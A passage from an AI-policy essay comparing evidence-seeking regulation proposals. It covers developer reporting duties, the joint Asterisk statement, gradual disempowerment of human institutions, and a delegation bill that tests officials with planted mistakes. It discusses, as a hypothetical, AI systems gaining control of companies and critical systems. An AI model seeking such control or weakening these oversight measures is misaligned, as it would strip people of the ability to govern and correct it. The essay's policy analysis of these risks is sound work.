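- Developers would register their leading models and report on intended uses, internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security, computing power and shutdown procedures.
- The public would see redacted versions of these documents and regulators would see full ones. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of other developers.
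- Developers would label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

By their count, the European Union fully met nine of these goals in February 2025 and partly met five. Britain met only one, by having an institute. No country they examined let courts compare developers' documents. The law has changed since then, for example in California and New York.

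Casper and colleagues argue that voluntary disclosure won't produce the same evidence because companies have reasons not to write dangers down. They quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help an opponent in court. If every developer had to document its risks, companies would no longer gain an advantage by keeping quiet, and one with unusually thin records would look bad beside its competitors.

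They also answer the worry that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation. If that happens, they say, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers to do more. This is a fair reply to someone who wants decisions based on evidence, though it is less reassuring to someone who expects officials to overreact to alarming but weak findings, as they did in the swine flu programme.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the same phrase, "evidence-seeking policies", in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They want governments to monitor how people use AI and how it fails, and they suggest considering the evidence a policy would produce when weighing its costs and benefits. For example, open models make it easier for outsiders to study risks, while companies can more easily monitor how people use closed ones. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers know strikingly little about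 how criminals and other hostile groups use AI. Databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, so they contain what journalists found newsworthy and would miss almost all harms that don't occur as distinct incidents.

Support for gathering evidence has also grown among people who want a high standard for restrictions. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and 15 others wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies, the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper and colleagues found the article's proposed milestones, such as a classification of risks, too vague to act on. In a more specific successor article, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in Science in 2025, Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as respond to it, for instance by encouraging tests before release, monitoring harms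 after it, requiring more disclosure and protecting outside researchers.

These duties suit the early stages of a slow harm because reporting can start before anyone identifies a culprit. But most of them apply to developers, and most of the evidence about gradual disempowerment is in the organisations that use AI. A developer's report on its safety tests won't show that officials have stopped reading drafts. To cover that, the delegation bill would have to make agencies report too, for example on how many planted mistakes their officials catch.

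Reporting duties also leave the hardest decision open, because they don't specify how much evidence is enough or what happens if the reports remain ambiguous. A government could collect excellent data for 15 years while its agencies lost the ability to act on it. At some point it has to combine the duty to report with a trigger for action or a default that applies when the reports are ambiguous.

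### What both camps already accept

The policy section of the joint statement in Asterisk consists largely of evidence-seeking duties. Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* forecasters agreed that:

- Governments should require leading developers to be open about their safety measures.
- Independent auditors should regularly evaluate AI systems, both during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and independent safety researchers need legal safe harbours.
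- Developers should publish detailed reports on how and why they believe their systems are safe to use.
- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decision-making.

The signatories also agreed that rapid, secret improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous, and that the public should quickly receive information about trends, safety methods and incidents. A year later Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about its own acceleration, so at least part of this agreement has yet to affect how companies behave.

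The researchers behind the gradual disempowerment argument didn't sign the statement. They would probably object to little of it, since they also propose more measurement and human oversight. They would more likely complain that it doesn't go far enough, because an AI system can shape a decision without controlling it autonomously.

Narayanan has since moved closer to them on one subject. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he discussed a future in which AI systems own and run companies and hire and fire people. He called this future "already dystopian" whether or not the AI was aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic governance, whereas many people worry about it mainly because the AI might be misaligned. He thought that treating such a future as inevitable and hoping alignment would make it safe was "against safety, not for safety".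 He said preventing it would take policy, politics and a lot of hard work.

A structural theorist could have made nearly the same remarks. The remarks also show that Narayanan doesn't always wait for observed harm, since hardly anyone has yet worked for a company owned by an AI system. He objects because of his view about who should hold power, so he doesn't need to estimate the probability of disaster. But by his own principle, he would still have to justify a legal ban to people who could reasonably reject that view, including some who think well-aligned systems might manage things better than people do.

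### Where the agreement stops

The signatories have different reasons for not putting AI in control of critical systems. In a footnote to the Asterisk statement, the *AI 2027* forecasters say it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI once developers have rigorously shown that it is aligned or adequately controlled. For them the restriction is a safety-first rule, and a developer could eventually meet the burden of proof. Narayanan's objection to AI-run companies doesn't depend on alignment, so evidence of alignment would not answer it. Both camps support the restriction now, but they could disagree about it if AI systems were shown to be trustworthy.

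They could disagree much sooner about partial control. A company whose human directors approve everything an AI system recommends is still legally run by people. Narayanan would presumably dislike it, but a ban on AI ownership wouldn't cover it. A law that covered it would have to define how much attention a director must give the system's recommendations, as the delegation bill would have to do for officials.

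The joint statement's agreement on safety reports also doesn't settle what happens when a report is unconvincing. Suppose a developer publishes its reasons for believing a model is safe, and independent auditors find serious gaps in them but no evidence of danger. A safety-first rule would require the developer to wait, while a harm-first rule would allow it to release the model. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably want to know how restrictive the delay was and whether a lighter measure would be enough.

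Parliament would face a similar choice if a benefits office failed to report how many planted mistakes its officials had caught. Courts sometimes allow a judge or jury to assume that evidence a party withheld would have hurt that party's case. The delegation law could apply the same idea by suspending an office's permission to delegate until it supplied the figures. The office would then have the burden of producing evidence that only it could collect, but it wouldn't have to prove that society was safe.

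A normal-technology author could accept this fairly easily, because the penalty falls on a public agency that can end it by reporting. Agreement would be harder if the agency reported on time and its figures showed a small decline that could be chance. A structural theorist would want the agency to start rebuilding its staff, while a normal-technology author might prefer to wait for another year's results.
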